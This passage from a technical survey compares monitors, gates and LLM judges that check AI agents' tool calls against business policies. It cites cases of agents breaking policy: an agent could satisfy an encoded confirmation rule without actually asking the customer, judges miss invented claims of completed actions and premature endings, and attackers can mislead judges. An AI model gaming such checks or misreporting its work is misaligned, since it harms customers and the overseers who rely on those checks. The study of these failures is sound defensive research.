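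In a test with Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, Agent-C discarded an average of 18 tokens each time it ran the model when it deleted only the bad call, compared with 257 when it resent the prompt. Deleting only the bad call also gave a higher safe success rate, at 42.1% against 36.5%, and conformance was 100% with both methods.

### Agent-C's results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call. They used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and added 34 adversarial tasks in which the user tries to get the agent to break the policy. The conformance figures below are averages over three open-weight Qwen3 models and all the tasks. The safe success rates are for the largest of the three, Qwen3-32B, on the non-adversarial tasks.

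| Guard | Conformance | Safe success, retail | Safe success, airline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 35.8% |

Conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their safe success rates rose by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model and task set. Without a guard, Claude followed the policy in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks but only 24% of the adversarial ones. In one adversarial task, it tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account although the customer had paid by credit card. These models date from 2025, and current ones may well break fewer rules without a guard.

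As with Soteria, the 100% is partly true by construction, because Agent-C enforces the same encoded rules that define conformance. With this enforcement, even an agent that picked its calls at random would score 100%. The result shows that the implementation works, since a bug or a call that bypassed the gate would have lowered the score, but not that the encoded rules capture the English policy. To test that, someone would have to label the traces using only the English policy.

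The policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before certain actions, but the gate checks tool calls and does not interpret the conversation. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which records the confirmation in the trace, so the gate can require that call before the action. However, an agent that calls `action_confirmed` without asking the customer would also satisfy the encoded rule.

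AgentSpec's 82.3% also reflects the rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for it themselves, not just what AgentSpec can do. Its checks can be just as deterministic, so its misses mean that those rules did not cover everything. For example, they did not enforce the limits on flight cancellations. More thorough rules, with custom code where needed, would probably have scored higher.

The safe success rates are more informative than conformance because they use τ-bench's own test of whether the agent completed the task. Agent-C had the highest rate on the retail tasks with both Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B. On the airline tasks, Agent-C led with Qwen3-8B, but AgentSpec was slightly ahead with Qwen3-32B.

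### AgentLTL: warning the agent or ending the run

Agent-C requests new calls until one complies. Elkoussy and Perez tested two other responses with AgentLTL. "Block and warn" refuses a violating call and explains why, but allows the call if the agent repeats it with the same arguments, so it doesn't guarantee compliance. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

The benchmark has 12 workflow templates, such as looping over a list and choosing a tool for each item. The tools have names like `tool_a` and do integer arithmetic, so failures reflect how well a model follows the procedure rather than what it knows about the world. Tasks need between 2 and 50 calls. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly and derives the constraints from the resulting reference trace.

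The compliance score is 1 minus the violated constraints' share of the total weight. If R1, R2 and R3 had equal weights, T would score 1/3, because it satisfies only R1. Each model did 360 runs in each setting.

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Forced termination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
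| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. The other two got slightly worse, but they already had the highest scores without enforcement. Forced termination was the worst setting for three models according to the scores, though the paper's text gives four. Termination leaves the agent no chance to recover, and the calls the agent can no longer make count as violations.

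Every model did worst on global order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of its unguarded runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on global order. In the MANTRA tests, by contrast, missing calls were far more common than misordered ones. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since AgentLTL's contain long loops with a strict order, and models sometimes send calls in parallel that should come one after another.

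Outside a benchmark, ending a run can also do damage. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a procedure halfway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the shop's agent cancels an order and the gate then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. For procedures like this, the gate should check the approval before allowing the cancellation, or the shop needs a way to undo it.

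### The compliance score as a training reward

The same score can help train an agent to follow procedures, because it gives partial credit for a partly correct trace. Elkoussy and Perez used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simplified tasks. Half of the reward was based on compliance, a quarter on the correctness of the answer, and a quarter on how closely the trace matched the reference.

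On the full benchmark, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two kinds of workflow absent from the training tasks, compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and correct answers from 7.7% to 46.2%, so the model seems to have learned something more general than the procedures it was trained on. One template, which combines nested loops with branching, stayed at 0% correct.

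It is unclear how much of this came from the compliance score, since the reward also included the other two terms. The experiment used only one small model. A compliance of 0.775 still leaves many violations, so this kind of training could reduce how often a gate has to intervene but could not replace the gate.

### VIGIL and MENTOR

VIGIL, from Li and colleagues, enforces the written instructions that come with packaged agent skills. It turns raw tool calls into typed events, translates the instructions into temporal rules about those events, and checks each rule with one solver query. If a rule fails, the solver also identifies the events responsible. VIGIL blocks a call that breaks a prohibition or is made before its preconditions are met, and checks obligations when the run ends.

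In their main example, an agent estimates how a car's camera is moving and uses the estimate to find moving objects in a video. A rule requires the agent to validate the estimate before any later step uses it. The agent skips this and validates only the final output, which passes its format check. Each call looks fine by itself, so the monitor can detect the violation only by tracking that estimate across calls. The rule has the same form as R5, with the estimate in place of the order.

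On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Because the solver is deterministic, the errors presumably come from the translation of the instructions, the conversion of calls into events, or behaviour that the trace did not record. A gate's guarantee can fail for the same three reasons.

MENTOR, from Anand and colleagues, also guides the agent toward its next step. It compiles the temporal rules in advance into a graph whose states store the remaining formulas, as in progression. At each state, the graph marks the tools that would break a rule and those that would help meet an outstanding requirement. In their travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking anything, must not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and must eventually make a booking. If the agent tries to book first, MENTOR blocks the call and directs the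 agent to the distance check. MENTOR also blocks the call that ends the session until a booking has succeeded.

The graph models the agent and its tools as two players in a game, where each tool result is a move by the tools. This makes it stricter than Agent-C's query, which only requires that some compliant continuation exists, even if it depends on a tool returning a favorable result. MENTOR also marks a call as unsafe if it would make a later violation unavoidable.

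Anand and colleagues report that with MENTOR, small open-weight models complied better than unguarded proprietary ones. They also found that agents often repeat a blocked call if they get no advice. However, a language model labels the task and some of the tool outputs, so the verdicts are only as reliable as those labels.

### Tether: agents that run shell commands

Shell commands from coding agents are hard to screen because a single command can read files, change them and contact the network. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. The monitor infers what the command did from its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system. If the policy allows those actions, the monitor keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests;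 otherwise, it discards both.

Tether uses labels on files instead of LTL. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then uploads the report again with the same command. A filter that checks only the command must treat both uploads alike. Tether marks the report as sensitive when the agent copies the inventory, so it allows the first upload and denies the second. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate copies. This enforces a temporal safety rule, but the policy only allows or denies actions, so it can't require the agent to take an action later.

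The policy engine comes with proofs in Lean 4, a language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. They show, for example, that the order of the rules makes no difference and that a denied action leaves the recorded labels unchanged. A policy's author can also prove properties of that policy, such as that no network access occurs after a sensitive file is read. The proofs do not cover the step that infers actions from system calls. Sistla and colleagues tested that step with generated inputs. It is cautious, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them.

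On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all attacks within its scope and raised false alarms on 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through systems Tether doesn't trace, such as background services, and attacks that break no rule about data flow.

### Amazon's policy tools

Commercial tools have moved from per-call rules towards temporal ones. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against policies written in its language Cedar. According to InfoQ (2026), Cedar evaluates one request at a time and always returns the same decision for the same request. It can therefore enforce R2 only if another program includes `approved` in the request. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can also refer to earlier calls.

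AWS's documentation for the gateway gives the example of an agent that may transfer money only if it looked up the same account's balance within the past hour. In the earlier notation this is `G ∀a (transfer(a) → O[0,1h] lookup(a))`, which combines the matching objects of R5 with the deadline of R6. The gateway can check such rules only if it can tell which calls belong to the same session, so AWS rejects requests without a session identifier. If someone changes the temporal rules during a session, the service ends the session because the recorded history no longer fits the rules.

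AWS Greenlight, released as a preview in December 2026, also helps write the policies. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a language model drafts rules from company documents and tool-call logs, and how automated reasoning checks the rules for conflicts. Before accepting a rule, a team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight then enforces the rules outside the agent and denies access to unapproved tools.

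Pogorelec does not say whether a rule can depend on earlier calls. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that it can, and that the solver searches every order of calls for a violation before the rules take effect. That would combine model checking with a gate. Dickson also points out that the analysis assumes tools return correct results, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified".

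### Which systems support temporal rules

Elkoussy and Perez, as well as Li and colleagues, classify AgentSpec as a system that checks each call separately. That description fits its rule grammar but not its custom code. The other research systems in the table are designed to keep track of earlier calls. They differ more in how they handle a rule that requires a later call.

| System | How it decides | Rules about earlier calls | Rules that require a later call |
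| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec | conditions on the current call | through custom code | through custom code at the finish |
| Cedar | conditions on the current request | no | no |
| Dogwood | conditions on the request and the session's history | yes | no, its rules look backwards |
| Agent-C | solver query for a compliant continuation | yes | session ends with an error status |
| AgentLTL | formula evaluated on the trace so far | yes | scored after the session |
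| VIGIL | one solver query per rule | yes | judged when the run ends |
| MENTOR | precomputed graph, with a solver for arguments | yes | agent cannot finish until it makes the call |
| Tether | labels that follow the data | yes, for data flow and privileges | no |
| AWS Greenlight | approved policies, enforced at a gateway or sandbox | yes, according to Dickson | not described |

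## Checking compliance with a learned model

A gate can enforce R1 and R2 by comparing tool names, but it cannot detect whether a refusal is courteous or misleading, so the shop needs a learned checker for R4. The shop can prompt a general-purpose language model, use a guard model trained to apply whatever policy it receives, or train a classifier on labelled traces.

### Prompting a language model as a judge

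An LLM judge needs no training, but its verdict depends heavily on what the prompt contains and what it asks.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured both effects on a simulated support desk much like the shop. A script handles each case correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy, checking eligibility, issuing the refund or escalating, and replying. A second program then changes one step, which gives 300 faulty runs of six types alongside 100 clean ones. Each faulty run has a clean original, so the difference between the judge's flag rates on faulty and clean runs shows how much it detects beyond false alarms.

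Four of the six fault types leave the final reply unchanged, so Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, could not detect them from the customer's request and the reply alone. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the clean originals just as often because the text was the same. When the prompt included every step and asked the model to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The 200 included 50 refunds without the eligibility check, which is this desk's version of R2.

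The instruction also affected detection. When the prompt included every step but asked the model to judge only the reply, the model still flagged every refund that lacked the check or had the wrong amount. However, it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of 400 traces when told to check each step, so its 99% detection rate doesn't show that it can tell violations from compliant traces.

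### DynaGuard and PolicyGuard

Small models are faster, but they usually need training before they can apply an unfamiliar policy. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies paired with simulated conversations. GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time, because language models judge rules best individually. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge a conversation against a whole policy. A third of the training samples included written reasoning, so users can ask for a quick verdict or have the model explain its reasoning first.

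On 543 test conversations with new rules, the largest DynaGuard model had an F1 score of 73.1% with reasoning and 72.5% without, so reasoning added little. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of violations caught). GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1%, and the Qwen3 model without the extra training scored 60.7%. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained mainly on a fixed list of harms, scored 13.1%. All of these tests used conversations, which differ from traces of tool calls.

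A guard model may not apply a new policy placed in its prompt. *SingGuard* (2026) attributes this failure to a shortcut in which the model learns to link certain content with fixed labels. Its remedy is to train the model on the same content under different policies, with a new label each time. The shop can test for the shortcut by giving the guard the same trace twice, once under R2 and once under a policy that requires no approval. The verdict should change.

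*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to read a rule and a trace of actions and output "violation" or "no violation". The training data for this classifier, PolicyGuard-4B, came from 733 recorded web sessions. GPT-4o drafted rules for the sessions, such as not clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step, and a larger open model labelled about 60,000 pairs of a rule and a session, imitating human labels.

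Training raised the classifier's accuracy from 69.0% to 90.1%. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 89.8% and was far slower. The classifier's accuracy was 90.8% on types of website left out of training, compared with 93.3% on types included in it. But when people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89.8% of the time. The classifier may have learned some of the labelling model's mistakes, which would be scored as correct on the benchmark.

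Missed violations make up 90.3% of PolicyGuard's errors. If the test set has the same share of violations as the whole benchmark, the classifier misses about 19% of violations and wrongly flags about 1.5% of compliant sessions.

### R4 and R3 in front of a judge

The trace T contains no refusal, so we use another session to illustrate R4. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a sale item, and the agent politely declines and adds that it has cancelled the subscription linked to the order. That claim is true only if some tool call cancelled a subscription. A judge with the policy and the trace in its prompt can in principle check both the claim and the refusal. A formula over tool names cannot recognise that the message claims a cancellation.

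A judge can easily miss the false claim. The subscription sentence is one of four invented statements that Mohammadi added to otherwise correct replies. In one such run, the step-checking judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure. It caught one of the four statements, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. Most of its explanations for the missed cases discussed the reply but didn't compare it with the evidence.

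A separate prompt that checks each claim in the reply might do better, though Mohammadi did not test one. Elkoussy and Perez used such a prompt in the groundedness tests described earlier, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether the trace supports every factual claim in an answer. They averaged five verdicts per answer. The judge agreed with their formal rule on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but two unrelated checks with the same rejection rates would agree on about 75%, because both checks rejected most answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

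To check R3, the judge must notice that something is missing. This should be easy in T, where the session ends without any message to the customer. If the agent instead writes "That's all sorted for you" after the refund, a monitor that waits for a `confirm` call reports a violation, whereas a judge can consider whether the message counts as a confirmation. This is useful if the shop accepts a confirmation in any wording.

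The judge may accept too much. Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5-14B run the support desk itself for 60 sessions, and a rule checker found that it had stopped too early in 13 of them. The step-checking judge passed seven of those 13, and in each the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the case. The judge did better on the 50 runs that Mohammadi's program had cut short, catching 44. Artificial violations were evidently easier to detect than the agent's own, although 13 sessions is a small sample and the same model was both agent and judge. Wen and colleagues likewise list missing final confirmations among PolicyGuard's common failures.

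PolicyGuard also has only two labels, so it cannot mark R3 as still open after step 3 of T. The shop should therefore use it to check response rules only when the session ends.

Some unfounded alarms are easy to filter out. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), the guard must quote the policy clause and the evidence for each alarm, and ordinary code checks that the quoted text appears in the input. The same model then reviews the alarm and drops it if, for example, the clause is optional or does not apply. This procedure can't recover a violation that the first pass missed.

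### What a judge can do without a formula

A judge can catch faults that nobody anticipated. Mohammadi's rule checker had eight rules, none of which covered an agent that fetches the order again instead of reading the policy. It missed all 50 of these faults, while the judge caught all 50 using only the written procedure.

Mohammadi later wrote a rule that requires the tools in a fixed sequence. It also caught all 50, but it flagged 27 of the 47 real agent sessions that the original rules had passed, while the judge flagged four. Nobody labelled those sessions by hand, so it is unclear how many of the 27 alarms were false. False alarms are still a real risk with formulas, because an agent can often do a job acceptably in several orders and whoever writes the formula has to think of them all.

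Judges can also check vague rules. One rule in DynaGuard's training data is "Avoid references to warfare". Nobody could list every such reference in advance, but a language model can apply the ordinary meaning of the words. Two judges may disagree on borderline cases, such as a customer who orders a chess set, but for many rules about tone, no other kind of automatic checker is available.

Code is more accurate than a learned judge where it can inspect the facts directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a hand-written program that queried the applications matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a learned judge that could retrieve extra screenshots when it needed more evidence matched 95. The judge had weaker evidence as well as a weaker method, so the gap is not due to reasoning alone.

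### Random events, long gaps and many rules

To test temporal reasoning by itself, Alamdari and colleagues generated traces of random events. Each step describes an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, for instance "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", so it is trivial to decide which propositions hold. Because the events are random, a model cannot guess from familiar sequences, as it might in real logs, where a payment probably follows an invoice. Half of the traces satisfy the rule, so random answers score about 50%.

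The simple formula is `F(A ∧ X F B)`, which means A happens at some point and B happens later. The complex formula is a tree of alternatives. A small version is `F(a ∧ X F((b ∧ X F d) ∨ (c ∧ X F d)))`, which requires a, then either b or c, then d. The full version branches four times, giving 16 permitted paths that all end with the same event.

The experiment varied three things.

| What increased | Length of the traces | Simple formula | Complex formula |
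| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | grew with the gap | smaller models declined from a gap of about 10 to nearly random answers; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models declined too; smaller models answered almost at random |
| Rules judged at once, from 1 to 20 | 500 steps for the simple formula, 1,000 for the complex one | accuracy fell, notably for smaller models | frontier models declined too |
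| Propositions per step, by describing several entities at each step | about 100 steps | smaller models declined; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models declined too |

A monitor would have made no mistakes in this experiment, because the labels are correct and the formula is given. The researchers therefore left their monitor out and compared it with judges separately, on agent logs.

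In a further test with seven patterns and traces of 200 steps, no format for stating the rule reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns. The models received each rule in informal English, in precise English, or in precise English with its LTL formula. One of the patterns, "whenever a triangle appears, a blue item should eventually appear", has the same form as R3. Rewriting R3 more carefully in the prompt may therefore not fix a judge that gets it wrong.

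The causes of the decline are hard to separate. In the first test, traces grew longer along with the gaps between events, so either could explain the decline. In the test with several complex rules, the gap changed along with the number of rules, from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five and 40 with twenty. The prompt also asked only for "VALID" or "INVALID", which discourages a model from writing out intermediate steps unless it reasons before it answers. The earlier results on transformers suggest that those steps can matter a great deal.

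The newest models in the experiment were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, both from 2025. Current models are much stronger and can probably handle much harder cases before they start to fail. Even then, frontier models could check a refund session of a dozen steps against three simple rules. The experiment is more relevant to agents that run for thousands of steps under a long policy.

The judges also had no tools. A judge that can run code could check the simple formula exactly with a short program, however long the trace. *FormalJudge* (2026) includes such a judge as a baseline, prompted to write a Python function that checks whether tools succeeded, whether the output matches their results and whether the agent disclosed failures. Running code removes the problem of distance, but the judge still has to interpret the rule correctly. If it writes a new program for each trace, its interpretation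 of R2 may vary, as any judge's may. The shop could avoid this by reviewing one program and reusing it, but that program would be a formal specification written in Python.

### A bound from test violations

The kind of bound used earlier for wrong refunds in R8 also works for a judge's misses. If the judge catches all of 300 unseen test violations, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. A judge with a miss rate of 0.99% would have only a 5% chance, (1 − 0.0099)³⁰⁰, of catching them all. One miss in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

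Some papers report two-sided intervals, which have higher upper ends than one-sided bounds at the same confidence level. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, so the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 3.6% with a two-sided interval and 3.0% with a one-sided bound. A comparison of judges should use the same kind of bound for each.

The calculation assumes that the 300 violations are independent and similar to those the judge will face later. Three hundred variations on a few faults don't meet this condition. Mohammadi's 50 invented promises used only four sentences, and the judge's success depended almost entirely on which sentence was used. For a bound, those 50 runs are therefore closer to four tests than to 50.

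### How rare violations affect the alarms

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 sessions, of which 200 contain a violation. With a miss rate of 1%, the judge would miss about two of them, with about a 5% chance of missing five or more. Suppose also that its specificity, the share of compliant sessions that it passes, is 98%. The other 2% of the 9,800 compliant sessions produce 196 false alarms. The judge then raises 394 alarms, about half of which are correct.

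The next table applies the same calculation to the error rates of two tested checkers. The PolicyGuard rates are the estimates above. The CXBench judge's false-alarm rate is based on only 27 compliant traces, so its row is a rough illustration.

| Checker | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with a 1% miss rate and 98% specificity | 198 | 2 | 196 | 50% |
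| PolicyGuard-4B | 161 | 39 | 150 | 52% |
| CXBench judge | 178 | 22 | 1,452 | 11% |

If violations were ten times rarer, the first judge would still raise about 200 false alarms but catch only 20 violations, so 9% of its alarms would be right. Reviewers would therefore spend a larger share of their time on false alarms as the agent improved.

The shop therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate as carefully as the miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 2%, it needs 149 compliant traces with no false alarms. The requirement is stricter for a judge that checks every tool call. If a session has 20 calls and the errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per call produces a rate of about 2% per session.

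### Confidence scores and abstention

A judge can also give a confidence score with each verdict, and the shop could send low-confidence cases to a person. This works best if the scores are calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) lists three common sources of such scores: the probabilities of the model's output tokens, the confidence that the model states, and the consistency of repeated answers. It describes them as often biased, unstable, overconfident or expensive. The invented cancellation came with a stated confidence of 0.92, so the shop should not trust stated scores without checking them.

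A score can be useful without being calibrated, as long as wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use labelled examples to choose a cut-off:

1. Run the judge on held-out cases with known answers and record its verdicts and uncertainty scores.
2. For a possible cut-off, count the cases with lower uncertainty and the errors among them.
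3. Compute an upper bound on the error rate from these two counts, as in the calculation with 300 violations.
4. Choose the cut-off that accepts the most cases while keeping the bound below the chosen limit.
5. In use, accept the verdicts below the cut-off. For the rest, let the judge search the web and try again, and abstain if it is still uncertain.

For example, if 300 of 500 test traces fall below the cut-off and the judge gets all 300 right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on accepted cases is below about 1%. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best weakens this claim, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this. They tested the method on factual questions, not agent traces.

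The shop would also have to set a separate limit on missed violations, using only traces that contain violations. The method's bound covers all errors together, and only 2% of the shop's sessions contain a violation, so a judge that passes every session would miss every violation and still have an error rate of 2%.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single verdict. For each labelled test trace, the shop computes a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the correct label. With 99 test traces and a target of 95%, it takes the 95th-smallest score as the threshold. For a new trace, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. A set with only "violation" or only "compliant" gives a verdict, and any other result goes to a person. The set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 95% even if the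 judge's probabilities are poor, but with a poor judge more traces go to a person.

That 95% is also an average over all sessions, so the shop again needs a separate threshold for violations. The method also assumes that new traces resemble the test traces, so that any of them could equally well have been the new one. A new agent model or a change in customers can break this assumption. An attacker posing as a customer can break it too, by writing messages intended to mislead the judge, which reads them as part of the trace. A bound measured on ordinary sessions may not hold for such attacks.

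A judge is also limited by the labels it is measured against. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) develops statistical guarantees that a judge agrees with people, but warns against reading them as "absolute correctness certificates". If the people who label R2 all misunderstand the policy, the judge can meet its agreement target and still be wrong.

### Repeatability, delay and new models

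Xiao and colleagues criticise the verdicts of LLM judges and PolicyGuard as stochastic and hard to reproduce. The shop can reduce this variation by always taking the model's most probable output, although repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. With this setting, the judge that saw only the reply gave identical verdicts and explanations for all 151 pairs with identical input in Mohammadi's first set of runs.

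A majority vote over several sampled verdicts helps only if the samples make different mistakes. Mohammadi's vote over three samples raised the time per trace from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds with no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three samples had flagged the run.

A ten-second check is acceptable in an overnight audit but slow before a tool call. PolicyGuard takes about 22.5 milliseconds per example on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 1,238 for Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues also tested it as a gate in a simulation, where it added about 0.27 seconds to a ten-step task. The share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 10.20% to 16.33%, and PolicyGuard blocked 71.97% of the violating actions. A formal gate for R2 would be faster and, with a correct formula and a complete log, would block every violation of that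 rule.

Updating the software that runs a judge's model can change the judge's decisions. Two months after the first runs, Mohammadi gave the same model the same traces on a newer version of that software. The step-checking judge repeated its decision on 392 of 400 traces, but the judge that saw only the reply did so on 289. The reply-only judge's false alarms on the 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23, but it was no better at detecting faults that leave the reply unchanged.

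Replacing the model changes more, and it is also the main way to improve a judge. In the synthetic experiment, frontier models handled long gaps that smaller models could not, and later models should handle even longer ones without any work on the rules. A formula for R2 improves only when someone rewrites it. But the 1% bound applies only to the combination of model, prompt and software that passed the test. When the shop repeats the test on a new model, it should compare the old and new verdicts one by one, because two judges with the same error rate can miss different violations.

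## Combining learned and formal checks

A language model can recognise an approval in a supervisor's message, and a formal monitor can then determine, without error, whether that approval came before the refund. A shop that uses both has to decide what each one checks.

| Division of work | Learned model | Formal part | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label, then monitor | decides which propositions hold at each step | computes the verdict from the formula | a definite verdict is right if the labels are |
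| Compile, then solve | writes the specification and often supplies the facts | checks facts or code against the specification | the conclusion follows from what the model supplied |
| Split by rule | judges rules about meaning, such as R4 | enforces rules about tool calls, such as R1 and R2 | R1 and R2 hold whatever the judge decides; R4 has a measured error rate |

### TRAC: learned labels and a formal monitor

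The monitor that Alamdari and colleagues built is called TRAC, short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. After each step of a session, it does the following:

1. It adds the agent's latest input and output to the history.
2. The labelling function decides which propositions are true. It may read the whole history, because "yes, go ahead" is an approval only if someone asked for one.
3. It rewrites the rule by formula progression.
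4. If the formula changed, it saves the step, the labels and the new formula as evidence for the verdict.
5. It reports the rule as satisfied, violated or still open.

Steps 1 and 2 of T leave the formula unchanged, so step 3 is the only evidence that T violates R2. A reviewer can go straight to that step.

TRAC's verdicts are sound only if the labels are perfect. Basic TRAC never revises a definite verdict, so after one wrong label it may report a violation for the rest of the session. Alamdari and colleagues therefore add a version that restarts the rule after every definite verdict, which also lets TRAC count repeated violations.

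Restarting can change what a rule means. Suppose `approve` is true only at the step where the supervisor approves. That step satisfies R2, so the monitor restarts `¬refund W approve`. The refund that follows violates the restarted rule even though the supervisor approved it. Using `approved`, which stays true after the approval, avoids this false alarm. The shop should therefore test its formulas with the restart switched on.

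### When a false label changes the verdict on R2

Suppose supervisors approve refunds by chat, so a language model has to assign the label `approve`, while the label `refund` comes from the tool name. If the model has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly labeling each step as an approval, the chance of at least one false approval in 50 steps is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%.

Many of these errors do no harm. Whether an error changes the verdict on R2 depends on where it falls:

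| Labelling error | When it changes the verdict | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| false `approve` | at or before the first unapproved refund | missed violation |
| missed `approve` | it was the only approval before the refund | false alarm |
| false `refund` | before the first approval | false alarm |
| missed `refund` | no other refund comes before the first approval | missed violation |

The probability that a false `approve` hides an unapproved refund is 1.5% if the refund comes at step 3, as in T. It rises to 18% at step 40 and the full 22% at step 50. If the refund has a real approval, a false `approve` makes no difference.

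Other rules are more sensitive to labeling errors. For a rule of the form `G ¬misleading`, one false `misleading` label at any step causes a false alarm, so the same error rate would flag 22% of compliant 50-step sessions.

Real labelling errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that mistakes "I'll ask my supervisor" for an approval will probably do so whenever the agent writes it. The shop can reduce the risk by labelling only messages that come from supervisors. With two such messages before the refund, the chance of a false approval falls to about 1%. Having supervisors approve through a tool would be better still, because the shop would then not need a language model to label approvals.

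The labelling function could also return "unknown". *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) studies monitors whose inputs are imprecise or missing. The method treats the rule as a symbolic formula and solves it again as observations arrive. Assumptions about the system can make the verdict more precise. For example, suppose the agent issues a refund at step 3, and it is unclear whether step 2 contains an approval. If supervisors approve only after a request, and the log contains no request, the monitor can conclude that the refund had no approval.

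Events can also be lost, corrupted, repeated or reordered on their way to the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for working out which rules are immune to these errors. R2 is immune to repetition, since a duplicate record of an approval or a refund doesn't change which came first. It is not immune to reordering, because the violation disappears if the log swaps steps 3 and 4 of T. The stricter rule of one approval per refund is not immune to repetition, because a duplicate record of a refund looks like a second refund without an approval.

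### TRAC against LLM judges

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with LLM judges on logs from three simulated environments:

- In a logistics problem, agents delivered 20 packages under rules such as "deliver package 2 before package 1".
- In a text-based cooking game, they had to examine each item immediately after taking it.
- In a science simulation, they had to go through a door in the step after opening it.

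Several language models received the rules and then produced the logs. Each auditing method then had to find every violation, and the researchers computed F1 scores over 40 runs. Some judges received only the rules in English, and others also received one to three examples per rule. A third group received the examples and a list of the propositions that were true at each step. TRAC used LTL formulas and labels from a language model.

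TRAC had the highest scores in all three environments, and small labelling models combined with TRAC outperformed the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the true labels did not reliably improve their scores. This suggests that the judges' main difficulty was reasoning about time, which fits the results on synthetic traces.

However, TRAC itself produced the answers counted as correct, using perfect labels that ordinary code extracted from the simulators. TRAC with perfect labels would score 100% by definition, even if a formula didn't match its English rule or the restart produced a false alarm. A judge that followed the English rule correctly would lose points wherever TRAC's answer differed from that rule. The experiment shows that TRAC with learned labels reproduces the formulas' verdicts better than the judges do. To test whether those verdicts match the intended rules,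 people would have to label the logs using the English rules.

The labelling models were mostly accurate, though not equally so in each environment:

| Environment | Accuracy of the six labelling models |
| --- | --- |
| Science simulation | 98–99% |
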